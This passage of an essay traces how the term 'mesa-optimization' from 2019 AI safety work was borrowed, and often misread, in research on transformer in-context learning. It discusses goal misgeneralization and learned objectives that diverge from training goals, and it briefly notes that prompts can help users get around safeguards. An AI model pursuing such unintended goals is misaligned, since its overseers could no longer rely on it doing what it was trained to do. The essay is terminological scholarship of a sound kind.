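Wikipedia editors caught a similar mix-up over "inner alignment" in the same month, while debating whether to delete the article on that term (*Articles for deletion/Inner alignment*, 2025). One editor wanted to keep it partly because a 2024 conference paper by Li and colleagues, about language models that control embodied agents, used the term. Another editor, Elestrophe, checked the paper and found that it used "inner alignment" to mean fine-tuning the model and "outer alignment" to mean retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up useful text and adds it to the prompt. Elestrophe concluded that the terms only marked "two separate stages of LLM training", with no obvious connection to the problem that the Wikipedia article described.

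The clearest case of mixing the two meanings in safety research is *Institutional AI*. Pierucci and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as models becoming internal optimizers with "objectives that diverge from specified training goals". This is narrower than the 2019 definition, which also covers optimizers that share the base objective. They then write that further papers "developed the hypothesis exploring its mathematical possibility", citing *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. That paper shows that an attention layer can take a gradient step, but it doesn't examine whether a model's objective could diverge from its training goal.

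Pierucci and colleagues also write of "proxy goals acquired in-context" that generalize differently in new situations. In the 2019 account, however, a model acquires its objective through training. A regression network acquires a small model of the current data in context, and it doesn't keep that model for the next sequence.

These slips do little to weaken the paper's main argument. Its evidence that models pursue unintended goals comes mostly from experiments on goal misgeneralization, such as the one in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Those results don't depend on whether the agent contains an optimizer, and they would still hold if the paper dropped its citations of research on in-context learning.

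Some less formal texts misstate where researchers have found mesa-optimization. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, an unfinished personal project page, counts the result of von Oswald and colleagues among the best examples of mesa-optimization "in the wild". That description is wrong because the result comes from small networks that they trained on regression problems specifically for the study. The page makes no claim about dangerous goals.

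*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* comes closer to the original worry. It describes the supposed optimizer in GPT as having "an objective other than the training objective". This is literally true of the regression networks, whose inner loss uses only the data in the prompt, but it wrongly suggests that their two objectives conflict. The post expresses excitement about the idea of an accidental mesa-optimizer, but it does not accept the larger claim and finds both of the papers it examines disappointing.

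### What the 2019 paper gets credit for

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* has a subsection on whether in-context learning is due to mesa-optimization, and cites Hubinger and colleagues together with von Oswald and colleagues. In its account, training leads the weights to represent a second optimization algorithm and an objective, so the transformer can produce its own learning signal from the data in the prompt.

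The 2019 paper contains the general idea of a learned optimizer with a learned objective, but not the idea of a learning signal built from a prompt. The closest systems that Hubinger and colleagues discussed were networks that learned from rewards supplied by the environment. Citing the 2019 paper for the term is reasonable, especially alongside a paper that describes the mechanism. But a reader who follows only the older citation will find a long argument about mismatched objectives and no explanation of how a transformer learns from examples.

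The meaning of "mesa-objective" shifts too. The review asks "for which mesa-objectives do transformers support mesa-optimization?" and goes on to discuss how complex a learning task a transformer can solve in context. In this usage, a longer list of mesa-objectives would mean a more capable model. Hubinger and colleagues asked which objective training had given a model and whether it was the right one. Counting the tasks the model could learn would not answer either question.

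One result in the review does bear on the 2019 definition. Bai and colleagues showed that a single transformer can choose between learning algorithms according to the prompt, such as one for regression and another for classification. Such a network resembles a circuit discussed in the forum debate about retargeting, which had several built-in losses and a switch.

The review finds "overwhelming evidence" that transformers can solve simple supervised tasks by mesa-optimization, but considers it unclear whether and when training on text leads to the same thing. It also acknowledges that researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use even for linear regression. "Overwhelming" fits the evidence that small transformers can learn to improve an internal estimate step by step. It is too strong for mesa-optimization as the review describes it, which also requires the network to represent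 an objective, because nobody has found such an objective in these networks.

### "Mesa" and "meta"

*Evolving Prompts In-Context* describes the main debate about in-context learning as one over "the mesa-optimization hypothesis", and the first paper it lists in support is by Dai and colleagues, who had written "meta-optimizer". Changing the prefix is arguably a correction under the 2019 vocabulary, but grouping the papers together is more of a problem.

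*Evolving Prompts In-Context* says these papers argue that models learn through updates resembling "gradient-based optimization of a principled objective". That description fits von Oswald and colleagues but not Dai and colleagues, who never identified a loss. The list also includes Fu and colleagues, who argued for something closer to Newton's method. The label therefore covers both sides of the dispute over which algorithm transformers learn.

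*Evolving Prompts In-Context* then cites work from 2024 as evidence against "such hypotheses" in language tasks. But a result can count against one of these proposals without counting against another. Deutch and colleagues had already distinguished gradient descent on the language model's own weights from gradient descent on a small internal model, and using one name for both makes that distinction easy to overlook when interpreting new evidence.

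TDWI translates "mesa" as "within", whereas Hubinger and colleagues had "below", and this change may also make the borrowing feel more natural. A reader who starts from "within" could easily take mesa-optimization to mean any optimization inside a forward pass, whatever its objective.

### The case for using the same word

The in-context learning papers are hard to blame for any confusion, because they explain how they use the word. The conference abstract of *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* defines mesa-optimizers in the same sentence that introduces them. Zheng and colleagues also define the term in their abstract, and they state the condition on the data that their result requires. The editor who turned that result into a claim about widely used models disregarded both the definition and the condition.

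The borrowed term also keeps most of its 2019 definition and stays close to what Hubinger and colleagues wrote about meta-learning. The main exception is the requirement of an explicit objective, which safety researchers disagreed about.

Still, the researchers have sometimes stated their own claim broadly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, a talk hosted by the safety research organization FAR.AI, von Oswald hypothesized that next-token prediction "is actually a gradient-based mesa-optimizer". He suggested that a model could repurpose this optimizer for in-context learning and potentially for chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This hypothesis goes well beyond what the experiments on synthetic sequences established. A listener who knew the word only from safety research could have concluded that every language model contains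 the kind of mesa-optimizer Hubinger and colleagues had warned about.

The talk took place at a safety organization, which is also a point in favor of the shared word, since the word brought the work to people who might otherwise have ignored a paper about linear regression. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* reproduces a conversation between two people about one of the papers. One claimed, perhaps half in jest, to be panicking, and the other was excited because "finally the mesa-optimizer people have something to poke at".

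Researchers can read the algorithm that the single linear attention layer learned from its weights, so they can use the layer to check whether a method for detecting optimizers gives the right answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* calls for such methods, to distinguish mesa-optimization from other forms of in-context learning. The layer is much less useful for practicing how to find and correct a wrong objective, because its loss is not a separate part that researchers could inspect or replace.

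The in-context sense also has some relevance to safety. The review's reason for studying in-context learning is that a prompt can change what a deployed model does, for example by giving it a dangerous new ability or helping a user get around its safeguards. This can happen in a model that has no goals of its own, so this research may help with safety even if it contributes nothing to inner alignment.

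### Other names

Nobody seems to have proposed a pair of names to distinguish the two senses. Researchers on each side have instead adopted narrower terms. The 2019 LessWrong post that called "mesa optimizer" too narrow suggested "malign generalization", and the later term "goal misgeneralization" covers many of the same cases. *AI Deception* discusses mesa-optimization under "goal misgeneralization", while Pierucci and colleagues treat the two as separate mechanisms. "Goal misgeneralization" describes how a system behaves in a new situation, so researchers can use it without showing that the system contains an optimizer. It can't replace the full 2019 sense of "mesa-optimization", because it doesn't cover a mesa-optimizer that shares the base objective.

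In research on in-context learning, "test-time training" and "test-time regression" describe layers that fit a model to their input, but papers about such layers still use "mesa" as well. The revised abstract of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* uses "subsidiary learning algorithm", which implies nothing about goals. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* uses nearly the same phrase, but only to explain the mesa-optimization hypothesis. The revised paper still has "mesa-optimization" in its title, so citing it for the new phrase also repeats the old term.
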